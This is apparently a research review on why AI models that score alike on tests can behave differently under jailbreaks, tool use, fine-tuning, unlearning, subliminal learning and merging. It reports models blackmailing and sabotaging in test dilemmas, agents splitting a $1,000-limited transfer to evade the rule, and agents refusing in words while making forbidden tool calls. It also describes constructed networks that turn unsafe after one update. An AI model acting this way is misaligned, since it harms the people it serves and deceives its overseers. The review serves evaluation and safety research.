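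With both methods, the good and bad copies looked alike in the early layers and separated in the later ones. Stitching a good copy to a bad one barely reduced accuracy until the first copy supplied more than three quarters of the layers, after which accuracy dropped significantly. Stitching two good copies or two bad ones barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Brown and colleagues infer that all the copies build similar general features first and diverge only near the end, where some rely on grammar and others on shared words.

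This is good evidence that internals can reveal a difference between models on inputs where their outputs hardly differ, but weaker evidence that an evaluator would have discovered the difference this way. Brown and colleagues chose their two groups by HANS score and didn't try to sort the copies by stitching or CKA alone, although they cite earlier work in which averaging the same models' weights yielded nearly the same groups. Neither method would have shown the evaluator that the difference concerned who visited whom.

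### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues interpret the BERT result as an instance of a general problem they call underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Test scores can't distinguish these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

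Two versions of a simple epidemic model can fit the same early case counts but predict different peaks. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions therefore fit the early counts equally well. But in the first, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, about 40%. More data from the first weeks wouldn't help much, because it would mostly measure the same rate again.

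Underspecification causes defects that vary among identically trained copies of a model. In a more familiar kind of failure, the training data reward the wrong thing, and the copies should share the defect. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink would help any model trained to do well on those photographs. Whether a fault in the hospital's old model is a good guide to faults in the new one depends on which kind of failure caused it.

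D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The effect depended on the type of damage, and with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on clean images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

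In another experiment, on gender stereotypes, researchers pre-trained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave the models sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a person named by profession, and measured how much each model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender. They compared those changes with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 for the least stereotyped model to 0.51 for the most. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so choosing the most accurate model wouldn't have helped avoid the stereotype. Models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar correlations.

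D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment with their five pre-training runs. Scores on the standard test again stayed within about one point, while scores on HANS and similar tests varied widely, partly depending on the pre-training run.

### Variation in models trained to refuse

BERT and ResNet-50 are small, old models, and neither was trained to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on safety behavior in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three language models, with a billion weights each, from separate pre-training runs. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts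 that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals.

Researchers tested whether the same prompts tended to succeed on both models in each pair. Two models from the same pre-training run had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the text differed too. Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce the model, because small irregularities in how graphics chips carry out calculations lowered the correlation to about 0.84. The type of attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

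A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some disguises work on nearly every model and some requests fail on nearly every model. The training text also affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. The largest models in the study are tiny by current standards, and nobody has run the experiment on a frontier model, which would require several complete pre-training runs. Within those limits, the result suggests that a hospital whose new model comes from a new pre-training run shouldn't assume it will resist the same attacks as the old one.

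Changing only the fine-tuning made the BERT copies behave differently on new inputs, but it made little difference to which jailbreaks succeeded in Chang and colleagues' models. This is possibly because those models' safety training included similar jailbreaks, whereas BERT's training examples gave little indication of how to handle swapped subjects. Fine-tuning for safety does not always give such consistent results, as Fraser and colleagues found when they changed only the seed.

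### When the training fits the test

Earlier training can also affect how a model responds to inputs its fine-tuning didn't cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an eight-billion-weight Llama model on synthetic documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set attributed them to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents favored cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions when asked about politics. The researchers call this a toy example, but it shows why matching answers about cheese would be poor evidence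 of matching values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case. Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional ethical dilemmas. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, which Claude Sonnet 4 took in an average of 22% of cases across three scenarios.

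The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate on the test only to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misaligned behavior on a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations.

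They then tried training data that looked much less like the test, conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. About three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas had, and the model trained on it also did better on the audit. So two versions of the same model scored nearly the same on the dilemmas but differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

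The same pattern appears in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the training less well than the experiment does.

One version had practiced on near-copies of the test, so this division, unlike the one among the BERT copies, wasn't an accident of the random seed. Anyone who checked the training record would have had a reason to distrust that version's score, without running another test or examining the weights.

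Some gaps are much narrower. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on harmless data mixed with a little bad data, such as computer code with security holes. Earlier research had found that training on such code alone can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Mixing in harmless data reduced or removed the problem on the usual test questions. But models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their responses as Python code, which resembled the bad examples. A hospital that tested such a model only in plain English could miss this misbehavior.

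### From chat to action

For many models, inputs change most when a developer gives them tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the environments in which Claude 4 practiced harmless behavior were conversations without tools. They think this training had been enough for models used mainly for chat but left a gap when the models worked as agents.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this gap in five open models. They wrote matching versions of each harmful request, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools for tasks such as retrieving patient records or transferring money. A program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval.

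In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the harmful requests and Llama 3.1 70B refused 76.0%. An evaluator with a tolerance of one percentage point would call them equivalent. With tools, Qwen made unsafe calls in response to 54.4% of the requests and Llama to 28.9%. The gap remains if we count only the requests that each model had refused in chat, where Qwen made unsafe calls for 51.9% and Llama for 22.9%. Across all five models, this rate ranged from 10% to 52%.

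The versions for models with tools also named specific tools, so the wording might explain part of the change. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used the same prompts with and without tools. The models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules, while the smaller Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. Once the models could make transfers, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and Mistral in none. Llama did worse in four of the five types of prompt. In one example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000, while a model given the same prompt and the transfer tool sent $1,000 twice.

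Recommending a violation and attempting one are different measures, and each of these rates comes from a modest number of scenarios in a single task. Still, a bank that chose between the two models using the chat results would have picked the one that broke the rules more often.

Large, closed models have this problem too. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that models sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. This happened in 219 of about 4,500 attempts even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe further failures by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

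Two agents could have the same low rate of harm because one chooses its actions well and the other seldom acts. Without extra safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude often used no tools at all. In runs where the models used a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Command R 7B made the fewest unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' study, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. If the hospital rewrote its instructions to encourage tool use, an agent that had caused little harm because it seldom acted could become much more dangerous.

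### The behavioral reply

Someone who judges models by behavior can answer that further behavioral tests exposed all of these differences. The BERT copies scored differently on HANS, and nobody had to examine a network to learn that Qwen and Llama act differently once they have tools. The internal study of BERT came four years after the behavioral one and depended on it. None of these cases requires a model to pass tests deliberately, so there is no special reason to think that better tests would have missed the differences.

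This is a good defense of the modest version of the behavioral position, that doubt calls for more testing, but it means giving up the strong version. The BERT copies were equivalent on the standard test by any reasonable tolerance, and the two Claude versions were nearly equivalent on the dilemmas, but treating them as interchangeable would have been a mistake in both cases.

The reply also leaves open how an evaluator should choose which further test to run. The designers of HANS succeeded because they suspected specific shortcuts. Kutasov and colleagues used a broad audit, but they say it can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action. Researchers usually publish differences that a test has exposed, so we can't infer from the published cases how many differences the tests have missed.

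Internal measurements don't yet fill that gap. Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with refusal in each of their five models, and a weaker signal along this pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Given one unsafe case and one safe case chosen at random, the signal identified the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. Because the researchers measured the signal while the models had tools, the result also doesn't show that an evaluator with only the chat test could have used it to tell Qwen from Llama.

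The hospital can get some guidance with less work by asking how its new model was made. If the model comes from a new pre-training run, Chang and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the tests against deliberate attacks. If its safety training consisted mainly of conversations, the hospital should test it with the tools it will use before giving it access to patient records. If the developer trained it on cases resembling a published test, the hospital should give that test little weight and write new cases of its own.

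## Whether equal behavior survives further training

If the hospital fine-tunes its new model on its own messages, any evidence that the model matched the old one comes from before that training. Networks A and B had identical outputs until one training step made them differ, but the difference appeared on the input used for training. Training on one input could also change the answer to another, which is a more serious safety concern. For example, training on appointment requests could make the hospital's model more likely to give out patients' addresses.

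### A step on one input that moves another

Two slightly larger networks, Model A and Model B, show how this can happen. Each takes two numbers as input and has two hidden neurons and no ReLU. Two weights, together called the readout, combine the neurons' values into one output. The input u = (1, 0) might stand for an appointment request and v = (0, 1) for a request for someone's address, with the output measuring how far the model complies.

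| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights of the two neurons | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Readout | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Hidden vector for u | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for v | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output on u, before and after one step | 1, then 1.21 | 1, then 1.31 |
| Output on v, before and after one step | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0.1 |

For any input (x₁, x₂), Model A outputs x₁. In Model B, the first neuron has the value x₁ + x₂ and the second has the value x₂. The readout subtracts the second from the first, which also gives x₁, so the two models give the same output for every input.

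A developer then trains each model to output 2 on u, taking one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. Because both outputs start 1 too low, the step adds 0.1 times u's hidden vector to the readout, and 0.1 times the old readout to the first-layer weights that carry the first input number. In Model A, the readout and u's hidden vector both become (1.1, 0), so the output on u is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. In Model B, the readout becomes (1.1, −1) and u's hidden vector becomes (1.1, −0.1), so the output is 1.21 + 0.1 = 1.31.

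The first number in v is zero, so the first-layer weights that changed don't affect its hidden vector. The output on v can change only through the readout, which moved by 0.1 times u's hidden vector. So the output changes by 0.1 times the overlap of u's and v's hidden vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. In Model A the overlap is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the output on v stays at 0. In Model B the overlap is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the output rises to 0.1.

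If the developer keeps training until the output on u reaches 2, Model B's output on v rises to about 0.28, while Model A's stays at 0. Adding v to the training data with a target of 0 would move Model B's output on v back toward 0, but only after the first step, because until then the output is still 0 and there is no error to correct.

An engineer can make the side effect as large as she likes. Suppose she changes the weights of Model B's first neuron from (1, 1) to (1, q) and changes the readout to (1, −q). The output is still x₁ for every input, so no test of the model's outputs before the step can reveal q. But the overlap is now q, so one step moves the output on v from 0 to 0.1q, which is 5 when q = 50.

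### The theorem behind the example

Bakman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They start with a network that gives no forbidden answer now and would give none after one training step on a chosen set of examples. They then construct a second network that has the same output on every input but, after that same step, gives any forbidden answer chosen in advance. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell the two networks apart, so no black-box evaluation can certify what a model will do after an update.

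The proof concerns the last two layers, which are linear, and treats the earlier layers as fixed. "Input" here means the pattern of activity that reaches those two layers. The theorem has these conditions:

- Training takes a single gradient step on the squared error and changes only the last two layers.
- The hidden layer between them has at least two neurons.
- The model gets at least one of the update examples wrong.
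- If we multiply each update input by the model's error on it and add up the results, the sum has some overlap with the forbidden question, and the hidden vectors of the two don't lie along the same line.

The last condition excludes the example above because u and v don't overlap as inputs, but the mechanism is the same. The engineer stretches or shrinks the hidden layer along one direction and adjusts the readout to keep the current outputs fixed. As she does so, the output after the update moves continuously and without limit, up or down depending on the direction she chose, so at some point it must equal the forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues use the squared error for simplicity and expect the proof to extend to other measures of error. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers one step can produce may grow in proportion to the size of the hidden layer.

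The theorem shows that a fragile twin exists for such a network, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce one. Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile language models that failed tests of safety, honesty and privacy after one harmless update. These models don't settle the question, and unlike the theorem's twins, they need not match a safe model on every input. Ordinary models stayed stable under the same update. On one set of harmful instructions, an ordinary Llama 3.2's share of safe answers went from 97.5% to 97.3%. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility arises naturally.

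An evaluator can escape the theorem by carrying out the update and testing again, although the new result holds only until the next update.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and in ordinary models the damage builds up without anyone designing it. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on school math problems and, separately, on questions about biomedical research. Neither data set contains harmful requests. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model a set of harmful prompts. The table shows the share of responses that a classifier labeled harmful.

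| Model | Before | After school math | After biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 20.2% |

The two Llama models were the safest of the four before the math training and the least safe after it. A hospital that chose among these models by their original safety scores could therefore have chosen wrongly. It would have needed to know the training data to predict this, because Llama 2 was still the safest after the biomedical training. Tests of general ability did not reveal the loss of safety, since no model lost more than 0.6 points on standard tests of following instructions and general knowledge.

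These four models began with different scores. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem because it includes two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 that were initially test equivalent at zero tolerance, each with an attack success rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time on one version and 59.6% on the other. Part of the explanation may be that scores can't go below 0%, so a model that refuses by a wide margin and one that refuses by a narrow margin would both score zero.

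The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples that pushed a model's weights in nearly the same direction as harmful examples would. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate to more than 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples. This is the overlap between u and v on a larger scale. Someone reading the examples one by one would find nothing wrong with them, because their effect depends on how this particular model's weights respond.

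Developers can prevent or undo much of the damage. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed safety examples into the math training, Llama 3.1's rate of harmful responses was 12.5% instead of 28.3%. Their own method, which blends the most affected layers with those of a safety-trained copy, lowered the rate to 8.8%, below its level before the math training, and the model kept its gains in math. The hospital should also be able to detect this kind of loss easily by rerunning the original safety test after fine-tuning, because the loss shows up on ordinary harmful prompts.

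### Knowledge that comes back

Rerunning the old test is less helpful when the goal was to remove something from the model permanently. Suppose a hospital's model was trained on a former patient's records, and she asks for them to be deleted. The developer could retrain the model without the records, at great expense, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. Afterward, neither the retrained model nor the unlearned one answers questions about the patient, so the two would look equivalent on a test of those questions.

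*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) introduced benign relearning, a way to look for a difference. Researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on other data, such as public information related to the deleted material, and ask the original questions again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a strict version in which the new data contain none of the deleted material. A model retrained without that material should still be unable to answer after this fine-tuning, but unlearned models tend to recover the material.

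Further training can quickly restore deleted knowledge. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods pushed accuracy on the deleted material below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. After one training pass on similar but distinct material, accuracy was usually above 45%, and after five passes it was about 50%. The study's own method kept accuracy below 40% throughout.

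*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarizes earlier research on image models in which further training on only the retained data restored the forgotten material for most unlearning methods. A model retrained without that material resisted this effect. If the further training had taught the models something useful for the test, it would have helped the retrained model too, so the unlearned models must have kept something that the retrained one lacked.

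Unlearned models with similar test scores can also differ in how much deleted material they recover when trained further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods by pairing saved versions of the models, one from each method, that had nearly identical accuracy on the deleted material and performed about equally well on general text. Both then went through the same relearning procedure. On both data sets in the comparison, models from one method consistently recovered less than their partners from the other.

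As with u and v, how much deleted knowledge comes back depends on how closely the new data are related to the old. *BLUR* (2025) tests this with relearning texts that vary in how closely they relate to the deleted subject. For one benchmark, these covered loosely related films and celebrities, car brands, and meaningless filler. All the relearning texts undid some of the unlearning, and those that overlapped more with the deleted material undid more. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which unlearning lowers the probability of the deleted answers but may leave the structure behind them in place. A training step on new text then makes those answers more likely if the text is more strongly coupled to them than to their replacements. The account covers only knowledge the model acquired in fine-tuning, not in pre-training.

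Further training doesn't always fully restore what a model has unlearned. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text remained well below the original model's accuracy on questions about biology and cybersecurity. *UNO* (2025) reports opposite results for two kinds of image generator. After 50 further training updates, models that had unlearned a handwritten digit produced it less often than a retrained model did, but every unlearned model of face photographs produced more faces of the forgotten kind than the retrained one. *UNO* concludes that a model's behavior just after unlearning isn't enough to predict how well it will resist relearning.

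The same study left out a much larger image collection because retraining a model from scratch would have cost too much. That expense is why developers turn to unlearning, and also why evaluators checking a deletion often have no retrained model to compare with. Even without one, the hospital can fine-tune the unlearned model on the data it plans to use and ask it about the patient again.

### Good advice in the wrong place

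A test repeated after fine-tuning can also miss a problem if it covers the wrong subject. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a second paper from the same group, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was proper in its context, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data so that others can check their results. They tested whether the models would carry that advice over to situations where it was wrong, such as an app handling its users' sensitive data.

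They built three such pairs, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. In the second pair, the training examples were about choosing farm animals by sex, as breeders do, and the test questions were about treating men and women equally. In the third, the training examples described real dangers, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and the test questions were about people's physical safety. Training examples that an AI judge flagged as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%, had been removed.

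The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each set. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The effect on physical safety was smaller, particularly for the Llama models, which had already given many misaligned answers there before fine-tuning.

Three broader alignment tests detected almost none of this. On these tests, the models trained on the data-sharing advice gave misaligned answers at most 3.8% of the time, about the same as before. In this respect context confusion differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples makes a model misbehave in many areas. A hospital that fine-tuned its model on research-data policies and then reran a general safety test would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

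Bakman and colleagues propose an explanation similar to the example of u and v. In the original models, the training questions and the test questions already had similar representations. Training moved both in similar directions, so the test questions began to trigger the behavior meant for the training questions. To test whether this similarity was a cause of the misalignment, the researchers reduced it during training. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases, and the models still learned most of what the training examples taught.

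Rephrasing the test questions to share as little vocabulary as possible with the training examples reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so the similarity between them was only partly a matter of wording. General safety data didn't reliably help, even when the researchers added 4,000 such examples to the 1,000 on data sharing. But 50 examples of good answers about users' privacy were enough to return the privacy models to their original rates. Showing the models a few good answers on the relevant subject along with the question also worked in nearly every case. Both remedies require someone to guess in advance which subject is at risk.

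Bakman and colleagues designed their data to produce this effect by having an AI model write each training example with a matching test question, so we can't infer much about ordinary data sets from the size of the increases. They also searched Dolly, a widely used collection of instructions, for questions that involve picking or rejecting one of several options, such as which vehicles to avoid if we don't want to risk a flat tire. Fine-tuning on the 391 examples they found made models more willing to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which kinds of applicant to avoid hiring. The increase was larger than after fine-tuning on 391 random examples from Dolly. This is better evidence that the problem can arise by accident, though they still had to pick out the relevant examples and write matching test questions.

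### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where, unlike in context confusion, even a careful reader can't see afterward how the training examples resemble the behavior they produce. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student often came to name the owl as its favorite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

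The effect appeared when the teacher and the student started as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights and offered a theorem to explain why a shared start matters. Under suitable conditions, when a student imitates the teacher's outputs, its weights move in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, whatever the outputs are about.

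Here is a rough version of the argument. Let δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let g list how strongly each weight affects the output on some training example. On that example, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·δ. One gradient step of size α on half the squared error changes the student's weights by α(g·δ)g. The dot product of this change with δ is α(g·δ)², which can't be negative. Each step therefore moves the student partly in the direction the teacher moved, or at worst perpendicular to it. If the student has different starting weights, its g is also different, and this guarantee no longer holds.

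Models A and B behave this way. Suppose the teacher is Model B after its training step, which outputs 1.31 on u and 0.1 on v, and the student is trained only on the teacher's output for u. Before this training, no test could distinguish a student that starts as Model A from one that starts as the original Model B. When the student that starts as Model B has been trained to match the teacher on u, its output on v also rises to about 0.1, although it was never trained on v. The output on v stays at 0 for the student that starts as Model A.

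In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the main result in Qwen 2.5, but found a weaker effect in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral. They also extended the result to other preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher. Reading the numbers would not have revealed the teacher's preference. A classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

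### An artifact of one method?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) posed the strongest challenge to the importance of the effect. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the addition can change each table of weights. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at high and low ones, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. If subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a developer could avoid it by fine-tuning all the weights.

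Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trace the weak transfer at low ranks to the learning rate, or step size. Low ranks need larger steps. When the researchers tuned the step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as the rank rose. A student trained at rank 1 on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that favored cats named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Nief and colleagues were therefore right about full fine-tuning at this scale, but Feng and colleagues found that it also transfers the preference with far more data.

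Two other groups also found transfer with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by steering its internal activity instead of instructing it, and fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia, a small model. The claim that the effect is only an artifact of LoRA therefore looks wrong, although LoRA, which many developers use, makes the effect much stronger.

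More importantly for testing, Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often showed only when the opening instructions in the test matched those in the training. They trained Qwen, with its default instructions in place, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At the rank with the strongest effect, "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of Qwen's answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. An evaluator who tested without the default instructions would have seen little of this effect.

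### How much the shared start matters

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need a shared start. They used versions of Pythia that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. For each combination, they ran many trials and selected those where the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. In these trials, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model. It was 6.0 points when the two models shared starting weights but not data order, 1.9 when they shared data order but not starting weights, and 0.8 when they shared neither.

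Some transfer therefore occurs without a shared start, but it is usually slight. The medians understate the contrast because they leave out trials without a clear effect, which were 3% of the trials with the same model and 81% of the trials in which both properties differed. Students from the same model had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of from its numbers. These are very small models, and Tang and colleagues caution that the effect may differ in larger ones.

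Ordinary tests don't measure how readily a model picks up a preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise hardly changed the model's preferences, but it made subliminal learning substantially stronger. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference develops separately from its ability to acquire one during pre-training, so a version that is a poor student may still be an effective teacher.

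A love of owls is harmless, and the evidence that dangerous traits transfer is weaker. Morgulis and Hewitt note that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in this way, but that the reported effects are modest and diffuse. Still, developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and the hospital might do the same to save money. If two candidates perform equally well but only one shares the teacher's base model, that one is more likely to inherit habits that the training text doesn't show. After training, the hospital should test the model on subjects that the text never mentioned, using the same opening instructions that it will use for patients.

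## Whether equal behavior survives merging

Instead of fine-tuning its model, the hospital could merge it with one that another organization has already trained on medical conversations. The merged model might fail the hospital's safety tests even if both original models passed them. Even when two models give the same output for every possible input, merging them can produce a model that behaves differently from both.

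### Two swapped neurons

A network can return its input unchanged by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). One hidden neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. For an input of 3, the neurons have the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3 − 0 = 3. For −3, they have the values 0 and 3, and the output is 0 − 3 = −3. A copy of the network with the two neurons in the opposite order gives the same outputs.

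| | First neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | Second neuron's incoming and outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| Swapped copy | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| Average | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Averaging the weights position by position makes them all zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. An unequal blend only shrinks the output. If the swapped copy contributes a share λ of each weight, the merged network outputs (1 − 2λ)²x, which is a quarter of the input when λ = 1/4.

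Averaging the original with an exact duplicate would change nothing. The duplicate and the swapped copy give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them, but only the duplicate is safe to merge with the original.

The remedy is to put the copy's neurons back in the original's order before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noting in 1990 that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing its function. For separately trained networks, nobody knows the right order in advance, and there are too many possible orders to try them all. One of the paper's methods runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the neurons whose activity is most alike. Another compares only the weights, one layer at a time, and usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

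### Measuring how badly averaging fails

Researchers measure the damage from averaging by following the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and calculating the error L of the blended network at each point. The barrier height is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

The first term is the blended network's error, and the bracket is the average of the two networks' own errors, weighted in the same proportion as the blend. In the example, the squared error on the input 1 is 0 for both networks and 1 for the halfway blend, so the barrier height is 1. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly connected.

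In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most pairs of networks produced by ordinary training are linearly connected once their neurons are in matching order. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier completely for networks trained on handwritten digits. They needed much wider networks to do the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Matching reduced the barrier by 67% on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. They also constructed networks that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training didn't produce these.

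A milder form of the collapse to zero often remains. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes how averaging can shrink the variation in a network's internal activity, which rescaling afterward can help correct. Rescaling couldn't fix the network with the swapped neurons, because its activity is zero for every input. Very wide networks may avoid the problem without any matching. According to research summarized in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), as networks get wider, the average of two behaves more like the two working side by side.

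### Two clusters of BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are sometimes hard to average, even though they usually keep their neurons in the same order. They used the 100 BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues' experiment, whose scores were nearly equal on the ordinary test but varied widely on the HANS sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

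Juneja and colleagues blended pairs of copies drawn from the five that did best on those sentences and the five that did worst. Blends of two good copies worked well on the ordinary test, and so did blends of two bad ones, but blends of a good copy and a bad one made more errors. Mismatched neurons don't seem to have been the cause, because when they tried Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method, it left every neuron where it was.

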